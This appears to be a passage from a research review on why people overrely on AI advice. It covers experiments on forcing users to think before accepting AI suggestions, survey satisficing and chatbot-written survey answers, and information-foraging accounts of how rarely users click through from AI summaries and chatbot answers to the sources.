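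The analysis covered 199 people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs. Each person answered 13 questions with each of two randomly assigned designs. The first question in each set was for practice, and the AI was wrong on three of the other 12. Participants earned $2.50 for about 15 minutes, and the only bonus was $3 for the top performer in each of three batches, so most people had little to gain from being accurate.

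When the AI was wrong about the main source of carbohydrate, people with the simple designs followed it 64% of the time, compared with 48% for those with the forcing designs. On these questions, people found the right ingredient 8% of the time with the simple designs, 27% with the forcing designs and 49% without AI. Forcing therefore recovered a little under half of the accuracy people lost to bad advice. For the whole decision, which included choosing the best replacement, the drop in overreliance from 30% to 26% was not significant.

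Across all questions, people identified the main source of carbohydrate 57% of the time with forcing and 56% without it. They did much better with forcing when the AI was wrong, so they must have done slightly worse with it when the AI was right. A user who tracked their accuracy would have seen almost no gain from the extra steps, as assumed in premise 4.

### What the ratings show

Researchers often cite this experiment as evidence that people dislike having to think. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off in which people gave the least favourable ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. But the average ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, differ much less than this trade-off suggests.

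| Rating | No AI | Simple designs | Forcing designs | Significant difference between simple and forcing? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would like to use the system frequently | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 | No |
| Found the task difficult | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 | No |
| Found the system complex | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 | Yes |
| Trusted the AI's suggestions | – | 3.91 | 3.72 | No |

People found the forcing designs more complex, but they could have been reacting to an extra button or screen rather than to extra thinking. None of the ratings differed significantly among the three forcing designs, so people who had to decide first were not clearly less happy than people who only had to click for advice.

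The evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who trusted the AI and wanted to use it frequently tended to do worse when it was wrong, while those who found the task difficult were better at identifying the main source of carbohydrate on the questions the AI got wrong. The design may not have caused these correlations. Someone who accepts every suggestion will probably find the task easy and like the AI, and will also get the answer wrong whenever the AI does. Noticing the AI's mistakes will also make people trust it less, whichever design they are using.

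The ratings don't show that forcing took no extra effort, either. The questionnaire asked whether the task was difficult, and people can put more effort into a task without finding it more difficult. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) go beyond the experiment's results when they write that forcing reduced bias but increased perceived difficulty and frustration. The difficulty ratings were practically the same, and the questionnaire didn't ask about frustration.

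People without AI found the task much harder and liked their system less. This looks more like effort aversion, but they also identified the main source of carbohydrate less often (42% of the time across all questions). They may have wanted the AI because it improved their answers.

Among the half of participants with a higher need for cognition, meaning they enjoy thinking more, the wish to use the system frequently fell from 3.75 with the simple designs to 3.44 with the forcing designs (p = 0.03). Among the other half, the rise from 3.73 to 3.86 was not significant. If aversion to effort explained the drop, it should have been largest among those who enjoy thinking least.

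Trust may explain this better than effort. With forcing, trust in the AI fell from 3.89 to 3.56 in the half of participants with higher need for cognition, but stayed at 3.93 in the other half. Perhaps people who enjoy thinking used the extra step to check the AI, found mistakes and thought less of the whole system. This explanation is uncertain because Buçinca and colleagues measured need for cognition with only four questions and analysed each half separately, without testing whether the two halves differed.

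The 30-second wait is a particularly poor test of effort aversion, since people can wait without thinking. Over 13 questions, the waits added up to six and a half minutes, in a study that took about 15 minutes and paid the same however long people spent. The design in which people ask for advice requires only a click, and the one in which they decide first requires an answer, which can be a guess. The average liking of 3.62 for the forcing designs therefore mixes reactions to waiting, clicking and thinking.

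### Whether thinking first helps

Users have more reason to accept being made to think if it improves their work, but later experiments have had mixed results on whether it does. In *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*, Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2025) had 34 employees of a large company create chatbot training data by answering questions on topics such as parental leave. For each of eight tasks, employees had a reference document and an AI-written reply, and half of the AI's replies contained false information. In half of the tasks, depending on their group, employees wrote their own reply before seeing the AI's, read the document first, or saw relevant passages highlighted.

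False AI replies lowered the quality of the final replies from 5.77 to 4.34 on a rubric of six yes-or-no questions. None of the extra features significantly reduced this drop. There may have been little overreliance to prevent, since employees used some of the AI's text in 92% of tasks when its reply was accurate but in only 13% when it was false. The employees had the document in front of them and a warning that the AI might be wrong, while the people judging meals had only a photograph.

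In tasks without the extra feature, the group that sometimes had to write first used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% for the highlighting group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people found writing first too much work, so they relied more on the AI when they no longer had to do it. If so, requiring people to think first on some tasks could make them think less on others. But the difference between these two small groups was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.09). The analysis also combined tasks people did before and after they first experienced the extra step, so it can't show that they were compensating for earlier effort.

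The employees' comments give some support to the effort explanation. One complained about writing first because "it's always easier to edit someone's work than to start from scratch". Others found writing first helpful for confirming their answers. Complaints about the other two features had less to do with effort. Employees said that the document appeared again on the next page and that the highlighting often marked the wrong passage.

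Writing first also didn't stop people from abandoning their own replies. One employee wrote that they didn't have the information the customer wanted, then saw the AI's false reply and submitted a reworded version of it.

Ghosh and colleagues tested thinking requirements on longer tasks. They had 214 people review an AI's plan and draft for each of five writing tasks, such as summarizing a news article. They planted errors in three of the plans. One group had to work out what the AI had assumed in a step of the plan. A second had to pick the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed. A third did both, and a fourth just clicked "Proceed". Everyone then gave written feedback on the AI's work.

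People who considered the AI's assumptions accepted faulty work least often, and those who imagined a step failing accepted it most often (p = 0.008). Neither group differed significantly from the people who just clicked "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most. But when they adjusted for differences between tasks and people, the odds of giving accurate feedback were less than half as high with that question as with no question (odds ratio 0.45). So it is unclear whether any of the questions helped.

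The largest benefit comes from an experiment in which the AI was always right. In *Thinking Twice* (Hussein Keke, Eisenhardt and Meske, 2026), 130 people were given the bat-and-ball puzzle and the Monty Hall problem, which asks whether a game-show contestant should switch doors. People without AI got 33% of the answers right, and those who could consult ChatGPT from the start got 49%. A third group answered alone first, then could consult ChatGPT and answer again. They got 38% right on the first attempt and 67% on the second.

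The third group also sent ChatGPT about twice as many prompts per person (1.33 against 0.63). Thinking first seems to have helped partly by making people ask the AI more, whereas forcing functions usually aim to make people accept its advice less readily. The people with immediate access could get a correct answer by double-clicking a ready-made prompt, but they did so on at most about a third of the puzzles. They probably passed it up because they were already sure of a wrong answer. Effort aversion doesn't explain the choice, since double-clicking took almost no effort.

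### Rated effort and rated liking

Several recent experiments measured both how demanding a tool was and how people felt about using it. In the study by Su and colleagues, writers who had to draft first reported more effort than those with a standard chatbot and spent nearly five minutes longer on their essays. But they were not significantly less satisfied with their writing and rated the disruption to their work about the same (3.17 against 3.09 on a seven-point scale).

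Writers who only had to wait for text generation reported about as much effort as those who had to draft first. In both groups, the assistant guided people at first instead of writing for them, which may have caused most of the extra effort. The satisfaction question was about the essay, so a writer could be pleased with it and still dislike the tool.

Chen and Gero tested six demanding designs, and some annoyed people more than others. The minimum prompt length raised frustration more than three times as much as the answer-first design did. People mainly complained when the effort didn't help with what they were trying to do. One participant had already settled on an argument and wanted facts to support it, so the Socratic questions got in the way. This fits André's view that people object to wasted effort more than to effort as such.

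Effort also gave participants a stronger sense that the writing was their own, which they valued. All six designs had this effect, and the Socratic questions had the largest. When asked what chatbot they would design for themselves, many participants described one that could switch between questions and direct help, so they may be willing to think as long as they can choose when.

In *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), 21 people managed a simulated investment portfolio with two AI assistants. One recommended funds. The other asked people to write down their reasons for a planned change, then inserted its feedback into what they had written. The recommending assistant took less effort and offered more new ideas, while the other fitted better with people's own thinking and led to slightly better decisions. Overall preferences split evenly, though with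 so few people, the true share who prefer the more demanding assistant could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. Still, if effort were all that mattered, nearly everyone should have preferred the recommending assistant.

Effort alone also doesn't easily explain Ghosh and colleagues' results. Overall workload didn't differ significantly between their four groups. Participants who answered both kinds of question found them more demanding, but also more helpful, than participants who only considered assumptions did. Participants could earn a bonus for useful feedback, so they had a reason to welcome anything that helped them find errors.

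Ghosh and colleagues also interviewed 12 other people who had tried each kind of question and the version without questions. Only one preferred no questions overall, though two wanted none by default in everyday tools. Interviewees may have felt they ought to tell a researcher that they valued critical thinking.

Averages could also hide a few people who strongly reject thinking requirements. In *Drag or Traction* (2026), a small study of designers using AI to generate ideas, one participant copied the AI's text word for word when nothing prevented it, and rejected the more demanding versions. Another gave up in the last condition, apparently worn out by having to interpret the AI's output. If the people who rely most on AI are also the ones who reject such designs, a tool could have good average ratings and still lose the users it was meant for. But only one participant showed this pattern,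 and the meal experiment found no sign that people who enjoy thinking less are also less fond of being made to think.

### Few chances to refuse

Almost all of these results come from people who used a tool because a researcher assigned it to them. Su and colleagues paid participants $30 for about an hour, as did Chen and Gero, and Ghosh and colleagues paid £12.50 an hour. Anyone who left because they disliked the thinking would presumably have lost the money, so even people who strongly disliked it might have stayed. Students aren't paid to keep using a tutor, so these experiments may underestimate how many would reject one.

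The experiments could also overestimate rejection. People who do online jobs for a flat fee earn more per hour if they finish quickly, and few of them probably cared how many carbohydrates were in a stranger's lunch. They might be more willing to think about a decision that affects their own lives.

In the study by Ghosh and colleagues, the closest thing to refusal is dropout. They assigned people to four groups in rotation and attribute the differences in final group size to people leaving early. The group with no questions ended with 60 people, the group with both kinds of question with 59, and the groups with one kind with 45 and 50. If effort had driven people away, the group with both kinds should have shrunk most. But the differences are small enough to be chance, and nobody recorded why people left.

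The puzzle experiment by Hussein Keke and colleagues did let people refuse to think first, by skipping the first answer and going straight to ChatGPT. The average score on that first answer covers all 39 people in the group, which suggests few skipped it, unless skipped questions counted as wrong. But skipping a puzzle in a paid experiment saves much less effort than getting a chatbot to write an essay.

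Su and colleagues made a more informative observation when their timer unlocked text generation for 60 writers, most of whom still had much of the thinking to do. Only 33 used it. The other 27 stayed with the guiding assistant or worked alone, although they could have switched to the easier option with one click. Some may not have noticed the announcement or bothered to change the default setting.

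None of these experiments offered people both kinds of tool from the start and let them switch freely. Chen and Gero suggest studying designs that users can turn on and off over days or weeks. Researchers could then see whether people turn off a thinking requirement when it takes the most effort, or when it stops being useful.

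## Minimal answers to required reasoning prompts

An AI tool can require users to type a reason before they continue, but it cannot make them think of one. People who have to use the tool may type whatever it accepts. Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, since people can also fill in questionnaires without much thought. They know a good deal about recognising such answers but less about preventing them.

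### Satisficing

In 1991, the psychologist Jon Krosnick proposed a theory of why people give careless answers in surveys. To answer a question well, people have to work out what it means, search their memory for relevant information, combine that information into a judgment, and express the judgment in the form the survey requires. For example, a careful person asked how satisfied they are with their doctor would recall several appointments and weigh the good ones against the bad before choosing a rating.

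Krosnick borrowed Herbert Simon's word "satisficing" for stopping at an answer that is good enough. In weak satisficing, people take all four steps but cut them short, perhaps by recalling only the latest appointment. In strong satisficing, they skip the memory search and the judgment and pick an answer that looks reasonable. They might agree with whatever statement they are given, give everything the same rating or say they don't know.

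According to the theory, people satisfice more when a question is difficult, and less when they are able and motivated. This is close to premises 1 and 3, because difficulty and low ability make answering take more effort, and motivation depends on what people expect to gain from a good answer.

Suppose an AI recommends a statistical test for a student's data, then asks the student to explain why they agree. The student should recall what the test is for, compare that with the data, decide whether the test fits and write down why. A weak satisficer might remember that the test compares two groups but not check its assumptions. A strong satisficer would write "it makes sense" without looking at the data.

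### How often people take shortcuts

Conrad, Tourangeau and colleagues (2017), in *Reducing speeding in web surveys by providing immediate feedback*, ran six experiments on people who answer too fast. They counted an answer as speeding if it took less than 350 milliseconds per word of the question, or 3.5 seconds for a ten-word question. Most people can't read that fast, let alone think about the answer. But between 37% and 85% of people who got no warning sped at least once in seven questions. In the experiment with arithmetic questions, 11% of those who sped at all did so on all seven.

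The rates of speeding depend on the threshold. Conrad and colleagues cite a median reading speed of about 215 milliseconds per word for American college students, so some of the "speeders" may have read the question properly. But speeding was correlated with straightlining (giving the same answer to every question in a grid). *Using Instructed Response Items as Attention Checks in Web Surveys* also found that people who missed an instruction to choose a particular answer were more likely to speed, straightline, skip questions and contradict themselves. A tendency to avoid effort would explain why these behaviours occur together.

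Each shortcut has a likely equivalent when an AI tool asks for reasons:

| Shortcut in a survey | Equivalent with an AI tool | What a designer could log |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding | Submitting a reason before there was time to read the AI's answer | Time taken, relative to the length of the AI's answer |
| Straightlining | Giving the same reason for every suggestion | Repeated wording |
| Agreeing with any assertion | Restating the AI's own argument | Overlap with the AI's text |
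| "Don't know" or no answer | "Not sure", or an empty box | Share of boxes left blank |
| Very short open answer | "Looks good" | Number of words |

None of these signs is reliable by itself. An accountant who adds up a column and then writes only "total is correct" has done all the work the tool could require.

### Attempts to prevent shortcuts

Conrad and colleagues tested a warning that told people they seemed to have answered very quickly and asked whether they wanted to reconsider. Among people who answered too fast at least once, those who got warnings went on to do so on 10 to 24% fewer questions than those who got none. A single warning worked about as well as one after every fast answer, and few people quit because of the warnings.

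But slower answers were not necessarily more accurate. In the arithmetic experiment, 22.6% of people in the warning group got at least six of the seven questions right, compared with 22.0% of the others. Accuracy improved only among people with some college education but no bachelor's degree, from 16.0% to 22.2% (p = 0.04). Conrad and colleagues suggest that the questions were too hard for less educated people and easy enough for graduates to answer quickly. If they are right, a warning helps only when people could do better by trying harder.

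Minimum times and lengths are no more reliable. Writers in Su and colleagues' study could wait out the timer, and one participant in Chen and Gero's study padded prompts to reach the required length.

Another approach is to ask people at the start to commit to answering carefully. Conrad and colleagues found that 99% agreed, and that people who got this request answered an average of 2.0 questions too quickly, instead of 2.4. But Olbrich, Sakshaug and Lewandowski found that a similar pledge had no effect on data quality (*Evaluating methods to prevent and detect inattentive respondents in web surveys*, 2024). Qualtrics, which sells survey software, reports that a commitment request worked better than standard attention checks in its own experiment with about 4,000 people (*Improve data quality by using a commitment request instead of attention checks*).

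One small test is the most relevant to AI tools because it asked people to explain things in their own words. *Can you commit to this survey?* (Katz, Virgile and colleagues, 2021) asked 158 American homeowners questions such as what "private mortgage insurance" meant to them. Everyone who got the commitment request agreed to it, but it had no clear effect on how long people took or how much they wrote. Of those who had committed, 39% gave a substantive explanation of mortgage insurance, compared with 58% of the rest. With just over 30 people in each group, this difference could easily be chance.

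Attention checks, such as an instruction to select a particular answer, are better at detecting inattention than at preventing it, but even their detection results depend on the wording. When Olbrich and colleagues told people to leave an item blank instead of selecting a specific answer, the check flagged 16.8 percentage points more of them. Some of the people it flagged would therefore have passed the other check.

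Researchers have had more success getting people to answer questions they had skipped. In an experiment with about 3,100 people in ten countries, *The Effects of Interactive Requests on the Quantity and Quality of Survey Responses* found that follow-up requests reduced skipped questions by up to 47% without harming data quality. An AI tool could probably use such requests to get users to answer prompts they left blank, though the reasons they gave might not be good.

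### When AI tools ask for reasons

*Think Before You Accept* (Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec, 2026) provides the best evidence on requiring users to give reasons. Students in a data science course wrote a short research proposal and got eight suggestions from GPT-4.1 for improving it. The researchers had designed four to be flawed. One recommended a made-up or misapplied theory with fictitious references. Of the 129 students in the main comparison, 65 only had to accept or reject each suggestion, while 64 also had to write a brief reason.

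| | No reason required | Reason required |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted flawed suggestions | 65% | 41% |
| Accepted sound suggestions | 81% | 86% |
| Accepted all eight suggestions | 31% | 16% |
| Median time for students who accepted all eight | 53 seconds | 123 seconds |
| Median time for the other students | 121 seconds | 297 seconds |

The requirement made students much better at rejecting bad advice, and they accepted good advice about as often as before. The difference in how many students accepted all the advice was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.068).

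Many of the reasons students wrote were still perfunctory. Students who accepted flawed suggestions mostly wrote vague approval, such as "worth adding" or "it's reasonable". Others repeated the benefits the AI had promised, or wrote that extra evidence is always good without considering whether this evidence was. Some rejected every flawed suggestion with the same reason, "Not really necessary". Students who accepted all eight suggestions spent about 15 seconds on each, including typing.

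Students may have made better decisions despite giving such poor reasons because some of them thought more than they wrote. Being asked for a reason may also have made students suspect that something was wrong, although suspicion alone should have led them to reject more of the sound suggestions too. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of giving reasons from the effect of spending more time. Half of the suggestions were flawed, far more than a student would normally see, so careful reading helped unusually often.

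The written reasons can also make students seem to have thought more carefully than they did. Of the students who rejected the suggestion with the fictitious references, only 14 mentioned that it was factually wrong. Another 18 objected only that the theory was irrelevant to their argument or contradicted it. Those 18 made the right decision, but might have accepted an equally fictitious theory that supported their argument.

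People also seem to write less once they have the help they wanted. Choi, Phung and colleagues (2025), in *Reflection-Satisfaction Tradeoff*, added optional reflection questions to an AI system that gave hints in an online Python course. In the first trial, students asked before they got the hint responded 58% to 81% of the time, depending on the question. Those asked afterward responded in only 18 of 48 cases, and 11 of those responses just commented on the hint, such as "hint was not relevant".

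This fits premise 3, since students who already had a hint had little to gain from answering. Students who had to wait for one may have thought a good answer would get them a better hint, although the system ignored their answers in that trial. The comparison included only 25 students, so a few of them could have strongly influenced the result.

In a second trial, the system did use students' answers to write the hints. Some students only had to say what the bug in their program might be, while others also had to say how it affected the program and how they might fix it. The second group suggested fixes more often but was less likely to rate the hints as helpful (p = 0.017). Choi and colleagues see a trade-off between reflection and satisfaction and connect it to mental effort. But students rated the hints rather than the questions, and a student who has already thought of a fix has less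 to learn from a hint. One student in the first trial complained about being told something they had "already realized".

Asking again does not always produce a fuller answer. *Hybrid LLM-Embedded Dialogue Agents for Learner Reflection* (2026) describes a chatbot that followed up on learners' incomplete reflections. The answers that led to a follow-up averaged 2.6 words, similar to the bare answers students send to Khanmigo, Khan Academy's AI tutor. Of 24 follow-ups, 15 got no further detail. The chatbot could ask up to three times in a row, which frustrated some learners and led them to withdraw. Some follow-ups were out of context and others ignored how learners felt, so a short answer may have been a reasonable response to a poor question.

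### Letting a chatbot write the answer

People who don't want to write an explanation can now get one from a chatbot. In *Generative AI Meets Open-Ended Survey Responses* (Zhang, Xu and Alvero, 2025), 34% of participants from an online research platform said they had used AI to help answer open survey questions. *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025) used AI models to classify about 31% of answers in studies after 2022 as AI-generated. Such classifiers also flag some human writing, so the true share may be lower.

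Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, recorded what people did while filling in a survey about drones and privacy in the summer of 2025. They suspected people of using a chatbot if they repeatedly pasted in text from elsewhere, copied a question and pasted in an answer, or admitted using one. By this measure, 8% of people on Prolific, a platform popular with academics, used a chatbot, compared with 84% on Mechanical Turk. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so they may have been working together. The Prolific figure is therefore probably a better guide to what individuals do, at least in a five-minute survey.

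The suspected chatbot users don't seem to have saved any time. They took a median of 607 seconds, compared with 372 for everyone else, though the difference was not significant (p = 0.118). If they were avoiding anything, it was more likely thinking or writing than a long survey. They were less likely to answer a simple question about the survey's text correctly (67% against 91%), which suggests many weren't reading carefully. If people turn to AI when they get tired of thinking, a longer survey might be expected to increase chatbot use, but it did not on Prolific.

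Xu and Malkin then disabled copying and pasting for 51 people on Mechanical Turk, which mostly led to a different kind of shortcut. Of these people, 29% answered open questions with replies such as "yes" or "no", or with something unrelated, like "traffic jam" for a question about data policies. At least 27.5% may still have used a chatbot, and some seem to have switched off the code that recorded their typing. Asking people not to use AI looked more promising. On Prolific, suspected use fell from 8% to zero, but with 50 people in each group the difference was not statistically significant.

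Chatbots also make length a misleading sign of thought. On one open question, the suspected AI answers had a median of 31 words and covered four themes, while the others had a median of 12 words and covered one. A designer who treated long reasons as evidence of effort would rate users who had a chatbot write their reasons above users who wrote their own.

Repeated structures, uniform phrasing and superficial personal details may help identify AI-generated responses for a while. Magalhaes and Wessel (2025), in *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys*, used these signs to find 49 suspicious responses in two surveys. But Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors do little better than chance when an AI agent answers a whole survey in the role of a particular person.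 Logging pasted text may also miss such agents. When Xu and Malkin tested Anthropic's Claude as a browser agent, it often completed the survey with pasting disabled because it entered text without pasting.

### Where the comparison with surveys fails

A survey respondent usually has no use for the answers, but someone using an AI tool wants the result. This should make the user more careful if a mistake would harm them. It can also make having to give a reason more annoying, because the AI's answer is already on the screen and the user only has to fill in the box to continue. Asking for the reason before showing the answer avoids this problem, but then the prompt can't ask why the user agrees.

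The AI's answer also makes a perfunctory reason easy to write, because a user who agrees with it can often copy the explanation the AI has just given. Someone answering a survey question about their doctor, by contrast, has to invent an explanation or get one from a chatbot. Asking users for the strongest reason to doubt the AI's answer would make copying harder, though they could get that reason from a second chatbot.

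Survey respondents are also less likely to leave than students using an AI tutor. In four of Conrad and colleagues' experiments, at most 2.4% of the speeders in any group broke off the survey, so warnings could have caused few of them to quit. Students might respond to a similar warning by bypassing the tutor instead of slowing down.

### The same prompt a hundred times

Tao and colleagues' students had to give reasons for eight suggestions in one class. Someone who uses a tool daily might have to answer the same question hundreds of times. The following example uses invented numbers and is a prediction from effort aversion, not a finding.

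An office worker uses an AI to sort customer complaints and has to explain why they agree with each of its choices. As in the earlier worked example, a correct answer is worth 10, a careful check takes effort worth 1 and catches 60% of errors, and a quick look takes effort worth 0.3 and catches 40%. Reusing a stock phrase takes almost no effort and catches no errors.

At first, the worker expects the AI to be wrong 20% of the time. They also assume that a manager will read their reasons, and they value the good impression a careful reason would make at 1. By the tenth complaint, nobody has commented on the reasons and the worker has noticed few errors, so they expect the AI to be wrong only 10% of the time. By the hundredth, they expect 5%.

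| Time the prompt appears | Value of a careful check | Value of a quick look | Value of a stock phrase | Predicted reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0 | "The customer mentions a refund, but the main problem is that the parcel came late." |
| Tenth | −0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | "Parcel was late." |
| Hundredth | −0.7 | −0.1 | 0 | "Category fits." |

The survey evidence only partly supports this prediction. Conrad and colleagues found more speeding late in a questionnaire than early on, and more in the second of two monthly surveys. But some people may have been faster in the second survey because they recognised the questions. Warnings also worked about as well the second time, which suggests that people don't immediately learn to ignore them. However, two surveys may be too few to show how people would respond after a hundred prompts.

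Shorter reasons alone would not confirm the prediction, because the worker will also get better at sorting complaints and may need fewer words to explain a sound decision. Researchers could test this by planting errors in the AI's choices. The short reasons would be a sign of skill if the worker still caught as many errors at the hundredth prompt as at the first, but would have become perfunctory if the worker caught fewer.

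The example also suggests asking for reasons less often. Suppose the tool required reasons only for complaints that the AI gets wrong 40% of the time, and the worker knew this. A careful check would then be worth 1.4 and a quick look 1.3, even if nobody ever read the reasons, so the worker should still be checking carefully at the hundredth prompt.

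## Stopping at the first AI answer

When an AI tool doesn't ask users to give reasons, they can take its first answer and move on. Researchers had theories about why people stop searching long before chatbots existed. The best-developed one is about saving time, so it can explain why even someone who doesn't mind thinking would skip checking an answer.

### From least effort to foraging

In 1949, the linguist George Kingsley Zipf proposed that people tend to take whichever route requires the least work, which he called the principle of least effort. Library researchers applied this principle to searching for information. They proposed that people choose the most convenient and familiar method and stop as soon as they find something minimally acceptable, which is a form of satisficing. Expert searchers supposedly do this too.

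The computer scientist Calvin Mooers wrote in 1959 that people avoid an information system when having the information is more trouble than not having it. New information can show that work they have already done is wrong. A student who has built a paragraph around a chatbot's statistic may have this reason not to look up the source.

The principle of least effort doesn't predict when people will stop searching, because whatever result they stop at can be called minimally acceptable. "Effort" is also vague, since it can mean walking to a shelf, waiting for a page to load or thinking hard.

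Pirolli and Card (1999), in *Information foraging*, based a more precise theory on biologists' models of how animals look for food. An animal feeds in one patch of berries until it would do better elsewhere. For someone looking for information, a patch might be a web page, a forum thread or an AI's answer. People can't know what a patch contains before spending time in it, so they judge it by its "scent", which is cues such as a link's title. *Finding the Signal in the Noise* (2026) uses the theory to explain why blind people looking for technical help struggled with accessibility forums. The forums gave few cues about which posts were useful, and the theory predicts that people will leave such a source even when it contains the answer.

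A forager tries to get the most value for their time:

Rate of gain = total value gained ÷ (time between sources + time within sources)

Time between sources includes finding and opening a page, and time within sources is mostly reading. The forager should leave a source when it starts to yield less per minute than they could average elsewhere, counting the time it takes to get there.

### When a forager checks the answer

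Suppose a first AI answer gives a user 8 units of value in one minute. Checking it against two sources would take four minutes and add 1 unit, or 0.25 units a minute, while the user's other work yields 2 units a minute. After five minutes, a user who accepts the answer and moves on to other work has 8 + 4 × 2 = 16 units, compared with 9 for a user who checks it. A forager who maximizes value per minute would therefore accept the answer without checking it.

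The value of checking depends on how much harm an error would do. If a check has a 5% chance of catching an error that would do 20 units of harm, the check is worth 1 unit. The table shows three changes that would each lead the forager to check.

| Situation | Value of checking | Time to check | Value per minute of checking | Value per minute of other work | Forager's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
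| Original example | 1 | 4 minutes | 0.25 | 2 | Stop |
| An error does ten times as much harm | 10 | 4 minutes | 2.5 | 2 | Check |
| The tool shows the relevant passages | 1 | 20 seconds | 3 | 2 | Check |
| The user has little else to do | 1 | 4 minutes | 0.25 | 0.2 | Check |

Even when an error would do ten times as much harm, the forager might not open both sources. If the first source provides 8 of the 10 units in two minutes, it yields 4 a minute and is worth opening. The second then yields only 1 a minute, so the forager goes back to work.

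Real users know much less than this forager. *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways* (Stephens, 1988) lists among the assumptions of the biologists' patch model that the forager is completely informed and learns nothing useful along the way. A chatbot user has to guess how likely an error is, and a fluent wrong answer may show no sign that it is worth checking. Users may also misjudge how much time the AI saves them. The theory is therefore more plausible as an account of what people do given their guesses than as a claim that they stop at the right moment.

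### Clicks on search results

Even before chatbots, people clicked mostly on the first few search results, partly because search engines put the best ones there and partly because people favour whatever is at the top. *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility* (2026) credits Joachims et al. and Dupret et al. with the basic models of this bias. For over a decade, Google has also answered some questions with short extracts on the results page, and earlier studies found that such features can reduce clicks.

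In 2024, Google introduced AI Overviews, AI-written summaries at the top of many results pages. The best-known study of their effect is Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the same data more fully. The data come from 900 American adults who let Pew record their browsing in March 2025. About 18% of their 68,879 different searches produced a summary. People clicked on an ordinary result in 8% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one. They clicked on one of the summary's sources in only 1% of visits to pages with a summary. They also ended their browsing session more often after visiting a page with a summary than after visiting one without (26% against 16%).

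Google shows summaries more often for long searches and for questions, which may need fewer clicks anyway. The differences remained when Chapekis and colleagues adjusted for the wording of the search and for each person's habits, but they acknowledge that they can't show cause and effect. They also repeated the searches in April to find out which had produced summaries, so they may have misclassified some.

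*Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026) reports an experiment that avoids these problems. In January and February 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension for two weeks. For 374 of them, chosen at random, the extension removed the AI summaries and moved the other results up. Another 396 saw Google as usual. The table covers searches for which Google had a summary to show, about 42% of the total.

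| | Summary shown | Summary hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on unsponsored results per search | 0.38 | 0.61 |
| Searches with no such click | 72% | 54% |

For searches without a summary, the two groups clicked about equally often, so the summaries almost certainly caused the difference. They had this effect only at the top of the page, where they usually appeared. The first ordinary result lost the most clicks, falling from 0.23 per search to 0.12. Agarwal and Sen later reported that links inside the summaries drew only about 8% of all clicks.

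Foraging theory easily explains these results. A summary at the top supplies much of what the person wanted in a few seconds, so a further click adds less. But fewer clicks don't necessarily mean less checking. Without a summary, many people click a result to find an answer, not to check one, and someone who reads one web page and believes it hasn't checked anything either. Even with summaries hidden, more than half of these searches led to no click. As many as 68% of all US Google searches in early 2026 ended without a click to a website, according to UCLA Anderson Review's *Large Language Models Are Pushing the Web Toward Zero Clicks*.

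It is less clear that the summaries improved people's searches. The two groups were equally satisfied with Google and thought information was equally easy to find. Over 95% of people in each group noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. Perhaps the summaries saved too little time per search for people to notice.

An AI answer can also lead people to search more. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment with 37,561 readers on The Washington Post's website in October and November 2024. When they searched the site, some readers saw only a list of articles. Others also saw an AI answer above it, with links to up to five articles. The AI answer reduced the share of searches that led to a click on the ordinary list by 21 percentage points. However, 14% more of all searches led to a click on an article the AI had cited, and 11% more led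 to another search. About 21% of searches ended the visit in both groups.

Readers with the AI answer searched 29% more often and opened slightly more articles overall, though fewer per search. This fits foraging theory too, because a quick answer leaves time to look for something else. By Lee and colleagues' measure, these readers took in 62% more information per minute, but the measure counts every AI answer on the screen as taken in. People who search a newspaper's website presumably also want to read articles, so they may have clicked on cited articles mostly for that reason rather than to check the AI answer.

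### Whether chatbot users open the sources

Chatbot users rarely visit other websites from the chat. *AI Search as an Information Intermediary* (Shi, Gu and Zhu, 2026) analyzed browsing records from American desktop computers between October 2024 and July 2025. In these records, 5.4% of 409,133 ChatGPT sessions led to a visit to an outside website, compared with 31.1% of Google searches. Of the households that used ChatGPT, 74.4% never followed a link from it in those ten months.

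Some of this gap is unrelated to checking. People also use ChatGPT to draft emails or fix code, and many of its answers in that period were written without a web search, so there were no sources to open. Shi and colleagues couldn't see what people asked, but they could see which websites people visited within 15 minutes of a session. ChatGPT sessions led to outside visits most often when people were also browsing sites for developers (13.6%) or academic research (12.9%). These people may have had more to lose from a mistake or needed the documents themselves.

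People open few sources even when their task is to judge an answer. In *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, Ouyang and Narechania (2026) asked 12 students to evaluate the accuracy of answers from nine chatbots. The students clicked on references most often with ChatGPT, at a rate of about 12%, and hovered over them at a rate of about 22%. The sample is too small to estimate these rates precisely, and the students had no stake in whether the answers were right.

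By contrast, in a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults, about three quarters of those who answered a question about checking AI output said they did so at least some of the time (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, 2026). This is compatible with the browsing data, since someone who checks one answer in 20 can truthfully say they check some of the time. People may also check by opening a new tab, which Shi and colleagues would not have linked to ChatGPT. But people who mean to check and don't probably inflate the figure. In *Learning by Chatting?* (2026), which compared people learning with ChatGPT and with Google, a few participants wrote that they meant to verify something but didn't describe doing it.

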